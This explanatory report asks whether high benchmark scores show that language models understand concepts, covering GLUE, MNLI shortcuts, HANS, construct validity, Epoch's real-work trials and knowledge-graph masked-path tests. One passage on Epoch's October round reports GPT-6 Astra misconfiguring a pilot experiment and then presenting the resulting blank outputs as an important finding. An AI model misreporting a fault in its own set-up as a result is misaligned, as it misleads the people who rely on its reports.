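# Do high benchmark scores show that language models understand concepts? The evidence, including tests against knowledge graphs

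## What benchmarks, concepts and knowledge graphs are

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that process and produce text. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Several of the best-known benchmarks have "language understanding" in their names, and people often treat a high score on one as proof that the model understands the concepts in the questions. The strength of that evidence depends on how the model reached its answers, since the wording of a question can sometimes reveal the answer. Researchers have therefore devised more direct tests, many of which use a knowledge graph as a record of how concepts relate to one another. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts in which labelled links join things and categories.

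### How a language model handles words

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "so long and thanks for", where the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program picks one of the probable words, adds it to the end of the passage and computes new probabilities for the next word. In training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the word that actually came next more probable.

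A model can learn a good deal from this kind of prediction. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers", from which a model could learn that all three plants are kinds of flower. But it could also learn only that the word "flowers" tends to appear near the word "roses". Such a regularity in wording is a surface pattern, and it often leads to the same prediction as knowing the category would.

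This report refers to two designs of language model. GPT, from OpenAI, predicts each word using only the words before it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Google's model of the same name, which fills gaps in text. The researchers picked 15% of the tokens in the training text at random, hid most of them behind a mask, and trained the model to restore the originals from the words on both sides. In the sentence "The poodle is a ___ with a curly coat", BERT can use the curly coat to fill the gap, whereas GPT has only "The poodle is a". Researchers can therefore test BERT with a gap anywhere in a sentence, but with GPT the missing word normally has to come last. Nearly all of today's chatbots continue text as GPT does, while much of the older research on knowledge graphs used BERT and related models.

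### GLUE, a benchmark for language understanding

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is the standard example of a language-understanding benchmark. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from nine existing English tasks, each of which asks for a judgement about a sentence or a pair of sentences. They said they hoped for models with understanding "beyond the detection of superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs". Three of the nine tasks come up repeatedly in the debate about whether models understand concepts.

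MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) gives a model a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (labelled "neutral"). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took their premises from ten varieties of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides and government documents. For each premise, a paid worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. For example, the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" is paired with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The pair is labelled "neutral", presumably because a person may eat dairy for other reasons.

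The answer key for MNLI's test items is the majority vote of five people, the writer of the hypothesis and four checkers. On the cheese item, one of the four checkers chose "entailment". Across all the items the checkers saw, 88.7% of individual labels agreed with the majority, so a model can lose a point on an item where careful readers disagree.

RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) asks a similar question with only two possible answers, entailment or no entailment. It has about 2,500 training examples, compared with MNLI's 393,000. *GLUE* took it from a series of earlier competitions that used news and Wikipedia text. In one item, reproduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the first sentence reports that some 3,000 inhabitants of Slovenia declared themselves ethnic Italians in the 1991 census. The second sentence is "Slovenia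 has 3,000 inhabitants". The answer is no entailment, but anyone who only matched words would get it wrong, because the country, the number and the word "inhabitants" all appear in the first sentence.

QQP (Quora Question Pairs) is a paraphrase task in which the model must decide whether two questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website, mean the same thing. Joshua New gives an example of a matching pair in *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet*. One user asks "Should I learn Python or Java first?", and another asks what to learn first "if I had to choose between learning Java and Python".

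A system's GLUE score is its average over the tasks. The meaning of that average depends partly on how the system was prepared for them. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT by adding one small output layer and training a separate copy of the model for each task, with three passes through that task's labelled examples. Before BERT was tested on MNLI, it had been trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled questions of the same form. Developers of later models mostly skip this task-specific training and put the question in a prompt, with a few worked examples or none. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used benchmark for testing models this way, has 15,908 questions in 57 areas, including medicine and law.

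GLUE has only nine tasks, but it soon came to be treated as a general marker of progress for the whole field of language processing, as *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes. Little more than a year after GLUE's release, the best systems had scored above non-expert humans on it. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a harder set of tasks in the same style.

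### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions that a system answers correctly. An accuracy figure needs a baseline for comparison. Random guessing scores about 33% on MNLI, which has three labels in roughly equal numbers, and 50% on a two-way task with balanced labels.

Accuracy becomes misleading when one answer is much commoner than the other. In QQP about 63% of the pairs are not paraphrases, so a program that answered "not a paraphrase" every time would score 63% without reading a word. Suppose that a model judges 100 pairs in that proportion, with these results:

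| | Model answers "paraphrase" | Model answers "not a paraphrase" |
|---|---|---|
| 37 real paraphrases | 24 | 13 |
| 63 other pairs | 6 | 57 |

Its accuracy is (24 + 57) / 100, or 81%. Precision is the share of its "paraphrase" answers that are right: 24 of 30, or 80%. Recall is the share of the real paraphrases that it finds: 24 of 37, or about 65%. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a single figure that stays close to the lower of the two:

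$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here it comes to about 72%. The program that always answers "not a paraphrase" finds none of the 37 paraphrases, so its recall is zero and its F1 counts as zero too. Wang and colleagues therefore score QQP by the average of accuracy and F1.

All these measures depend only on the four counts in the table. Two models that give the same answers receive the same scores, even if one compared the meanings of the questions and the other compared their vocabulary.

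### Knowledge graphs

The answer key of a benchmark like GLUE consists of labels on particular sentences. A knowledge graph can also serve as an answer key, but it records how things and categories are related, regardless of the sentence they appear in. The term "knowledge graph" has no agreed definition. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) adopts an inclusive one, under which a knowledge graph is a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world, with nodes that represent entities and edges, or links, that represent relations between them.

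The unit of such a graph is the triple, a single fact made up of a head, a relation and a tail. The following three triples are enough to show most of what matters:

- (poodle, IsA, dog)
- (dog, IsA, mammal)
- (mammal, IsA, animal)

Each triple begins where the previous one ended, so together they form a path, and each step along it is a hop:

poodle → IsA → dog → IsA → mammal → IsA → animal

"Poodle" is three hops from "animal". A hierarchy of "is a kind of" links like these is called a taxonomy. Taxonomies are useful because they imply facts that nobody wrote down. No triple above links poodles to animals directly, but the three links together imply that a poodle is an animal. Properties also carry down the hierarchy, so if mammals are warm-blooded, dogs and poodles are too. Not every relation supports these inferences. ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, has a relation called RelatedTo,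 and a chain of RelatedTo links can connect two things that have little to do with each other.

Links have a direction, but a path can follow a link backwards through an inverse relation, written with a raised −1. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) gives the triple (dog, HasA, tail) as an example. Its inverse is (tail, HasA⁻¹, dog), so a path can go from "tail" to "dog" to "mammal" in two hops. Similarly, "poodle" connects to "beagle" in two hops, up to "dog" by IsA and down again by IsA⁻¹. *Knowledge Graph Guided Semantic Evaluation of Language Models For User Trust* (Roy, Palit and colleagues, 2023) uses inverse relations to join single links into longer paths, and also adds one-hop and two-hop paths to GLUE's items.

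Six graphs supply most of the material for tests of this kind.

| Graph | What it contains | Who curates it |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | English words in groups of synonyms, with links such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of" | Lexicographers and researchers at Princeton University |
| ConceptNet | Everyday knowledge about words and phrases in many languages | Speer and colleagues, from public contributions, games, dictionaries and expert-made resources |
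| DBpedia | Facts about named people, places and things | A research community that extracts them from the infoboxes (summary panels) of Wikipedia articles |
| Wikidata | Facts about things of every kind, in a form that computers can query | Volunteers, with the Wikimedia Foundation as host |
| Freebase | General facts about people, places, films and much else | A volunteer community, until Google, which had bought it, closed it |
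| UMLS (Unified Medical Language System) | Medical terms and the relations between them, from many health vocabularies | The US National Library of Medicine |

The graphs in the table are curated in different ways. Specialists built most of WordNet, while 18.1 million of ConceptNet's more than 21 million links come from Wiktionary, a dictionary that volunteers write. Even so, *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) recommends open, curated graphs as a source of related concepts over asking a language model such as GPT-3, whose answers are less reliable and hard to reproduce. The paper's procedure still includes cleaning ConceptNet's entries, for example by removing duplicates and phrases of more than three words.

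Several features of these graphs complicate their use as answer keys. A node in ConceptNet usually represents a word with all its meanings, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the dog's leash share a node, and a path through it may connect facts about the metal to facts about the leash. Hogan and colleagues note that graphs represent incomplete information by leaving out a link, so a missing triple may be false or just unrecorded. The graphs also overlap with one another, since ConceptNet includes WordNet and part of DBpedia, and with the models' training text. English Wikipedia made up about 2.5 billion of the 3.3 billion words in BERT's training text, and DBpedia's facts also come from Wikipedia, although from its infoboxes rather than the running prose used to train BERT.

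### What having a concept involves

A knowledge graph can record that a poodle is a dog, and a language model can complete "A poodle is a" with "dog". That completion doesn't settle whether the model has the concept of a dog, which depends on what a concept is. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, as they do about understanding, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), it is relatively uncontroversial that concepts are crucial to categorization and inference, among other mental processes.

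Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, describes how people use concepts both to sort things and to apply existing knowledge to them. For example, someone who thinks of a thing as a whale is disposed to infer that it is a mammal. Sorting alone is not enough for having a concept. English speakers reliably hear the difference between "r" and "l", but Shea points out that they can do this without any concept of those sounds that they could use in deliberate thought. Many theorists add that concepts must recombine freely, so that anyone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji.

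In tests of language models, a concept is a general category or rule, such as "mammal" or "slant rhyme" (an imperfect rhyme), that sorts instances and supports inferences about them. Having a concept commonly means being able to sort new cases, draw the inferences that the category supports, and do both consistently. The first two abilities would be hard to credit without consistency. A person who calls a poodle a dog but then denies that it is an animal does not seem to be applying one category throughout. Shea also ties concepts to conscious thought, but the working definition used here omits this because the tests examine only a model's answers and internal states.

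A benchmark score counts right answers, but a model can answer a question about poodles correctly because it has the concept or because "poodle" and "dog" often appear together in text. A wrong answer also doesn't reliably show that the concept is missing. Shea discusses a patient who believes that arthritis can occur in the muscles, when it is a disease of the joints. On most philosophical accounts, this patient still has the concept of arthritis but is mistaken about the disease. A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has a concept. Its performance on many connected questions, including some with wording that is new to it, is much stronger evidence.

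## What benchmark scores measure, and how a model can earn them without the concept

Reading a high benchmark score as a sign of understanding relies on the usually unstated assumption that a system without the concepts would have scored much lower. This assumption is often reasonable for exams taken by people, because examiners know roughly how students who don't understand a subject go wrong and can write questions to catch them. Language models may go wrong differently. They train on far more text than any student reads, and training can tune them to regularities in the questions that a person would never notice. The assumption therefore needs separate support for each benchmark, and researchers have shown that it fails, at least in part, for several well-known ones.

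### What a score does support

A test set is a sample of questions. If its items are a random draw from a larger pool, and the model did not meet them in training, the score is an estimate of how the model would do on the rest of the pool. For a score of 90% on 1,000 items, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

so the model's accuracy on the whole pool probably lies between 88% and 92%. The estimate holds whatever method the model uses to answer, so it tells us nothing about that method.

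What a score shows depends a good deal on where the test examples come from. For MNLI, the benchmark of premises and hypotheses, Williams and colleagues put only five of their ten varieties of English into the training set. They made one test set from those five and another from the other five. The larger version of BERT scored 86.7% on the first and 85.9% on the second, so what it had learned from fiction and travel guides carried over to letters and face-to-face conversation. But paid workers wrote the hypotheses for both test sets under the same instructions, so any habits in their writing carried over as well.

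*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Students take it without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle the same problems with larger numbers.

If the test questions were in the training data, a problem known as contamination, a high score does not show even that the model can answer new questions from the same pool. Bean and colleagues suspect contamination in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, because models have scored significantly lower on newly written questions of the same kind.

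### Answering with half the question missing

An MNLI item asks whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, so without the premise there is no question left to answer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested inference benchmarks by deleting the premises and training a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses and their labels.

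The classifier labelled about 53% of MNLI's test items correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, an older benchmark whose premises are photo captions, it reached 67%. The wording of the hypotheses gave clues to their labels. A worker who has to write a definitely false sentence about a picture of people will often use a negative, so words like "nobody" and "never" suggested contradiction. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" suggested entailment, because a safe way to write a true sentence is to make the original vaguer. Workers who needed a sentence that might be true tended to add a detail that the premise didn't specify.

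This showed that a model could earn a good share of the marks without comparing the two sentences. The researchers also had some evidence on whether stronger models earned their marks this way. They split the test items into "easy" ones, which the premise-free classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three inference systems they examined scored 77.0% on MNLI items from the same genres as the training data, with 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones.

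The system must have been using some information from the premises, because one that followed exactly the classifier's rule would have scored zero on the hard items. But the system's overall score overstated how well it did when the hypothesis contained no clues to the answer.

### HANS and the word-overlap rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, asked what rule a model might be using when it is given both sentences. They proposed three candidates, each of which gives the right answer on most of the MNLI items it applies to, and built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) on which the rules often fail. The table gives an item for each rule. In each one, the rule predicts entailment, but the first sentence does not entail the second.

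| Rule: predict entailment if... | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

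In the first item, the words of the hypothesis ("the", "doctor", "paid" and "actor") all occur in the premise, so a model that follows the overlap rule answers "entailment". A reader who understands English passives sees that the actor paid the doctor in the premise, while the doctor paid the actor in the hypothesis. The doctor may have paid the actor on some other occasion, but the premise doesn't guarantee it. The vocabulary is simple, and a correct answer requires only attention to who paid whom.

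MNLI's training data does little to teach a model that a premise can contain every word of a hypothesis without entailing it. McCoy and colleagues counted the training items with this complete overlap and found 2,158 where the answer was entailment and 261 where it was not. A model that always answered "entailment" on those items would be right 89% of the time.

The researchers generated 30,000 HANS items from templates and gave them to four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which scored about 84% on MNLI. The correct answer was "entailment" for half of the items. All four models did very well on that half, where the rules give the right answer, but their accuracy on the other half was mostly below 10%.

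A score that low is informative because guessing would give about 50%, and accuracy should have moved towards that rate if the items had merely confused the models. Getting nine out of ten two-way questions wrong takes a consistent rule, and the models made the errors that the overlap rules predict.

BERT may have been able to represent the difference between paying and being paid, since the models improved greatly when McCoy and colleagues added items like those in HANS to the training data. But a model could score nearly as well on MNLI with a shallow rule as with a better one. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, changing only the order of the training items and the random starting values of the output layer. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on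 HANS items that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

Later models did better. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, compared GPT-3 with RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT that had trained on MNLI. RoBERTa dropped from 89.1% on MNLI to 77.1% on HANS. GPT-3, which was given only a prompt with some worked examples, dropped from 77.6% to 75.3%. GPT-3 was no better than RoBERTa at HANS, but its MNLI score was a much better guide to its HANS score, plausibly because it never trained on hundreds of thousands of MNLI items and so had less opportunity to absorb their quirks. The HANS templates have been public since 2019, so a high score from a current model would be weaker evidence than it would have been for BERT.

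### Altered exam questions

Chatbots no longer need a benchmark's own training set, which removes one source of shortcuts, but multiple-choice exams have others. On a medical exam, the right option may be a phrase that often appears in text near the symptoms in the question, so a model can choose it without working out what is wrong with the patient.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reason through medical questions. They took questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer. A clinician reviewed the altered questions and found that 68 still made sense. A model that had reasoned its way to the diagnosis should find it missing from the list and choose the new option.

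All six models lost marks. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 9 percentage points, OpenAI's o3-mini lost about 16, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B lost 38. The first two are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. None of the six is among today's leading models. The test had 68 questions, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

One objection is that the altered questions are harder. A candidate can answer the original by recognising the best option, but to choose "none of the above" in the altered version, they must be confident enough to reject every other option, including a treatment that is second-best but defensible. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) reported that a "none of the above" option tends to make a question more difficult for people. Some of the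 lost marks could therefore reflect ordinary difficulty, or a reluctance to choose an option that is rarely correct in published exams. The models' scores fell by very different amounts, but that does little to answer the objection, because stronger candidates generally cope better with harder questions anyway.

The objection is strong against this study. Testing a group of doctors on both versions would largely answer it. If they lost 5 points where a model lost 38, difficulty could not be the whole explanation. The objection is weaker against HANS, where models erred in one predicted direction and scored far below chance. It is also weaker where the alteration leaves the difficulty unchanged. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question or renaming a character in an arithmetic problem changed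 scores drastically, though a new name should make no difference to anyone who can do the sum.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on new versions of GSM8K problems with different names and numbers. Some small models lost several points, but GPT-4o's average changed by less than one point. The test gave little sign that GPT-4o's score on these problems depended on the wording of the originals.

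### Construct validity across published benchmarks

Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty in testing things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed how well the makers of language-model benchmarks attend to it.

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out papers that did not present a suitable benchmark, and 29 expert reviewers checked the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded the ability under test (called the "phenomenon" in the review), the task, the scoring method and the claims. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step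 mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the scoring method is an exact match with the answer key.

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Defined the ability under test | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Reused data from an existing benchmark | 42.6% |
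| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the benchmarks' definitions to be contested, meaning that the ability being tested has many possible definitions or no clear one. Questions were also often chosen for convenience, with 12.3% of the benchmarks drawing only on readily available datasets and another 27.0% doing so in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

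These counts describe what the papers contain, and a benchmark can be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. The coding also involved judgement. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample omits benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Still, nearly half of the papers offered no evidence to justify inferring the ability from the score, as readers do when they take a high score as understanding. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has since begun grading individual benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that of the latest eight, it verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

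Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they are more cautious about interpreting it as a measure of logical reasoning. The same caution is useful when reading other scores, because claiming that a model has a concept usually goes at least as far beyond the test items as claiming that it reasons logically. For instance, a model with a good GLUE average may or may not be able to use "mammal" correctly outside the benchmark.

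### Estimating an ability from many benchmarks

If every benchmark is flawed, many of them together may still be informative. Kearns develops this idea into a statistical model in a thesis published online in early 2026, starting from methods that psychologists use to analyse exam results. Students who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry, and a latent factor model explains this by assuming that both marks depend on an ability that nobody measures directly. For language models, Kearns treats each benchmark score as a combination of a few hidden capabilities plus measurement error from sources such as mislabelled answers.

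Large language models tend to beat small ones at nearly everything, so the main "capability" that an ordinary latent factor model finds largely reflects the number of parameters. Scaling laws, a separate approach from computer science, predict performance from size. In a recent variant, researchers compress a table of benchmark scores into a few summary numbers and use these to predict scores on other tasks. This variant ignores measurement error, and Kearns argues that its summary numbers fit the quirks of the chosen benchmarks too closely.

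Kearns's structured capabilities model joins the two. In simplified form, with $i$ for the language model, $j$ for the benchmark and $k$ for the capability:

$$\theta_{ik} = \beta_k \log N_i + u_{ik}$$

$$s_{ij} = f_j\Big(\sum_k \lambda_{jk}\,\theta_{ik}\Big) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

In the first line, each capability $\theta$ depends partly on the number of parameters $N$, and the remainder $u$ covers everything else that makes one model better than another of the same size. In the second line, the score $s$ depends on the capabilities, weighted by how much the benchmark draws on each one ($\lambda$), and on an error term $\varepsilon$. The function $f$ turns the weighted sum into a score between the guessing rate and 100%. If two models have the same number of parameters but one trained on much more mathematics, the difference should show up in $u$ for a mathematical capability, whereas an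 ordinary factor model might not separate it from the effect of size.

Kearns fitted the model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models. The fitted model described the scores more simply than the latent factor model did, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

That improves on taking each score at face value, but it is of limited help in testing for concepts. Kearns appeals to the law of large numbers, by which the errors of many separate measurements tend to cancel, but this works only if the errors are reasonably independent. If the hypotheses in ten inference benchmarks all came from workers with the habits that Gururangan and colleagues found, a model that relied on "nobody" and "never" would do well on all ten. An analyst would then find a strong common factor and could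 easily label it "inference". The method identifies what scores have in common, but telling whether that is a concept or a shared shortcut requires items on which the two lead to different answers, as in HANS.

### Saturated benchmarks and real work

Many of the benchmarks in this debate are saturated, meaning they can no longer separate the best models. On MMLU, the 57-subject test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Gema, Leang and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so the last few points partly measure agreement with a faulty answer key. Hong, Burnham and Bye observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that models keep saturating new benchmarks every year, so harder replacements help only temporarily.

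Because benchmarks have become saturated, evaluators have started testing models on ordinary work. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded their work against the standard it sets for employees. Hong and colleagues report that the two highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision.

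A second round in November tested newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one figure.

The shortfall is a failure of generalisation, in the sense that strong performance on one pool of tasks did not carry over to another. More mundane explanations should be ruled out before concluding that the models lack concepts that Epoch's staff have. One is that an overall score can hide uneven strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows this for the two leaders of the October round. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. If Epoch's work draws on skills that count for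 little in the index, a model can lead the index and still fall short at the work, regardless of what it understands.

Task length also matters, because a benchmark question usually needs one answer, while a work task may need dozens of steps in a row. Suppose a model gets 98% of steps right and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. Over fifty steps, it succeeds only about 36% of the time ($0.98^{50}$). This calculation doesn't apply directly to Epoch's grading, which gives partial credit, but it shows how a model can do very well on single questions and still produce poor finished work.

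One failure from the October round bears more directly on concepts. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about what the models could do. A person who did this might not understand the difference between a result and a fault in the set-up, or might understand it but not have checked. The report's score can't show which, so an examiner would ask them to explain the difference, then give them other experiments with the same kind of fault to see whether they repeated the mistake.

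## Asking a model to fill in missing words on a knowledge-graph path

Answers to many connected questions are better evidence of whether a model understands a concept than any single answer, and a knowledge graph can supply many such questions. Hiding one word on a path such as poodle → IsA → dog → IsA → mammal creates a test question with a known answer. In May 2023, Roy and colleagues tested five language models this way. They concluded that such models learn plausible patterns of language without attaching concepts to them, but their experiment can't support a claim nearly that strong.

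Roy and colleagues also wanted to know whether the transformer, the design shared by BERT and the GPT models, encodes a graph of the words it processes. They had a technical reason to ask. For each word in a passage, a transformer computes how much weight to give each of the others, and a table of these weights looks rather like the table that records which nodes of a graph are linked. If a transformer does encode such a graph, it should be able to restore a path that has a piece missing.

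### From single links to masked paths

The researchers extracted about 300,000 links from DBpedia, ConceptNet, Wiktionary, WordNet and OpenCyc. OpenCyc is a hierarchy of concepts from Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense in formal logic.

The five sources are probably less independent than they sound. All 35 relations that Roy and colleagues list appear under the same names in Speer and colleagues' list of ConceptNet's core relations. ConceptNet also contains material from the other four sources, so most or all of the 300,000 links may have come through it. They would be under 2% of ConceptNet's links, and Roy and colleagues do not explain how they chose them.

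The researchers next join links into paths. In their example, the graph contains the links (apple, has, antioxidants) and (apple, is_a, fruit). Reversing the first link gives a path from "antioxidants" through "apple" to "fruit". The researchers then replace one word on the path with a mask.

| Path | What the model receives | Hidden word |
|---|---|---|
| antioxidants → has⁻¹ → apple → is_a → fruit | antioxidants has⁻¹ MASK is_a fruit | apple |
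| antioxidants → has⁻¹ → grape → is_a → fruit | MASK has⁻¹ grape is_a fruit | antioxidants |
| watermelon → is_a → fruit | watermelon is_a MASK | fruit |

The model processes the masked path as a line of ordinary text. In the illustration, "apple" and "grape" each get a probability of 0.4 for the first gap. Both are correct according to the graph, although "apple" is the word that was hidden.

Two features of this set-up could lower scores for reasons unrelated to concepts. First, a line such as "antioxidants has⁻¹" resembles little in a model's training text, and the wording of a prompt can affect the answer. Second, three of the five models tested belong to GPT-Neo, an open family of models that, like GPT, predict a word from the words before it. To fill the first gap in the table, a GPT-Neo model would have only "antioxidants has⁻¹" to use, while BERT could also use "is_a fruit", which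 comes after the gap. Roy and colleagues do not describe any adjustment for this.

### The case for paths over single links

Earlier researchers had mostly tested single links, for example by asking a model to complete (volvo, IsA, ?). Roy and colleagues consider this a weak test, because they think a concept's richness lies in how several relations connect it to others. "Volvo" and "car" occur together so often that a model could complete the link from that alone. A two-hop path adds a second link, from car to what a car can do. Following both links would seem to require treating a Volvo as a car and applying what is true of cars.

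The argument is reasonable, but the masked paths do not require a model to use both steps. In "volvo IsA car CapableOf MASK", a model can ignore "volvo" and continue a phrase about cars, because "car" is given. In "volvo IsA MASK CapableOf slow_down", "volvo" is enough to suggest "car". With one mask per path, the missing word always has a visible neighbour, and the link between them will often be enough to fill the gap. An item that required both steps would leave out the category, as in "Can a Volvo slow down?"

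The scoring has the same weakness because it treats each gap separately. *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (2023), by contrast, credits a two-hop path only when the model recalls both links. So in practice, the masked-path test is closer to a test of single links than the argument for it suggests.

### How %Top@5 works

For each gap, the researchers rank the model's guesses by probability and check whether the hidden word is among the first five. The percentage of gaps where it is gives the score, %Top@5. With $M$ gaps, and $r_m$ for the rank of the hidden word in gap $m$:

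$$\%\text{Top@5} = \frac{100}{M} \times \big(\text{number of gaps where } r_m \le 5\big)$$

One path the models failed on was "volvo IsA car CapableOf slow_down". Suppose we hide "slow_down", treating it as one word, and a model ranks its guesses as follows (the probabilities are invented).

| Rank | Guess | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | 0.22 |
| 2 | crash | 0.15 |
| 3 | drive | 0.12 |
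| 4 | turn | 0.08 |
| 5 | move | 0.06 |
| 6 | slow_down | 0.05 |

The hidden word, "slow_down", is the model's sixth guess, and only the first five count, so the model scores zero on this gap. Its first guess, "stop", is sensible, since a car that can slow down can generally stop, but the answer key contains only the hidden word. Five unrelated guesses would have scored the same. "Crash" is also marked wrong, even though ConceptNet's *car* entry lists it among the things a car can do, because the model has to find the one ability that happens to be on the path. The entry shows twenty abilities, including "roll over", "need petrol" and "head north", before the reader has to click for more.

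The measure also doesn't reflect how close a miss was. If "slow_down" had received 0.07 instead of 0.05, it would have ranked fifth and earned full credit.

Now take ten gaps, again with invented results. Square brackets mark the hidden word.

| Path | Rank of hidden word | First guess | Counts for %Top@5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| volvo IsA car CapableOf [slow_down] | 6 | stop | no |
| volvo IsA [car] CapableOf slow_down | 1 | car | yes |
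| [volvo] IsA car CapableOf slow_down | 14 | honda | no |
| antioxidants HasA⁻¹ [apple] IsA fruit | 2 | grape | yes |
| [antioxidants] HasA⁻¹ grape IsA fruit | 9 | seeds | no |
| watermelon IsA [fruit] | 1 | fruit | yes |
| [poodle] IsA dog IsA mammal | 4 | beagle | yes |
| poodle IsA [dog] IsA mammal | 1 | dog | yes |
| poodle IsA dog IsA [mammal] | 5 | animal | yes |
| tail HasA⁻¹ dog IsA [mammal] | 30 | tail | no |

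Six of the ten hidden words are among the model's top five guesses, so %Top@5 is 60%. Counting only exact first guesses would give 30%. Counting every first guess that makes a true statement would give 90%, because only the last one, that a dog is a tail, is false. Allowing five guesses partly makes up for correct answers missing from the key, but it can also give a model credit when its first four guesses are false, if the fifth is the hidden word.

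### Results for the five models

Roy and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, with 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, and three GPT-Neo models, with 1, 2.7 and 6 billion. The score rose steadily with size up to around 1 billion parameters, then levelled off. It varied by about 5 points either way between runs, though somewhat less for the larger models.

The curve flattens where the models change from BERT to GPT-Neo. The two families were trained on different text and use the words around a gap differently, so the change may explain part of the flattening. The flattening might also suggest that increasing size had stopped helping, and that the models still lacked something size could not provide. Testing several sizes of one family would have separated the two explanations.

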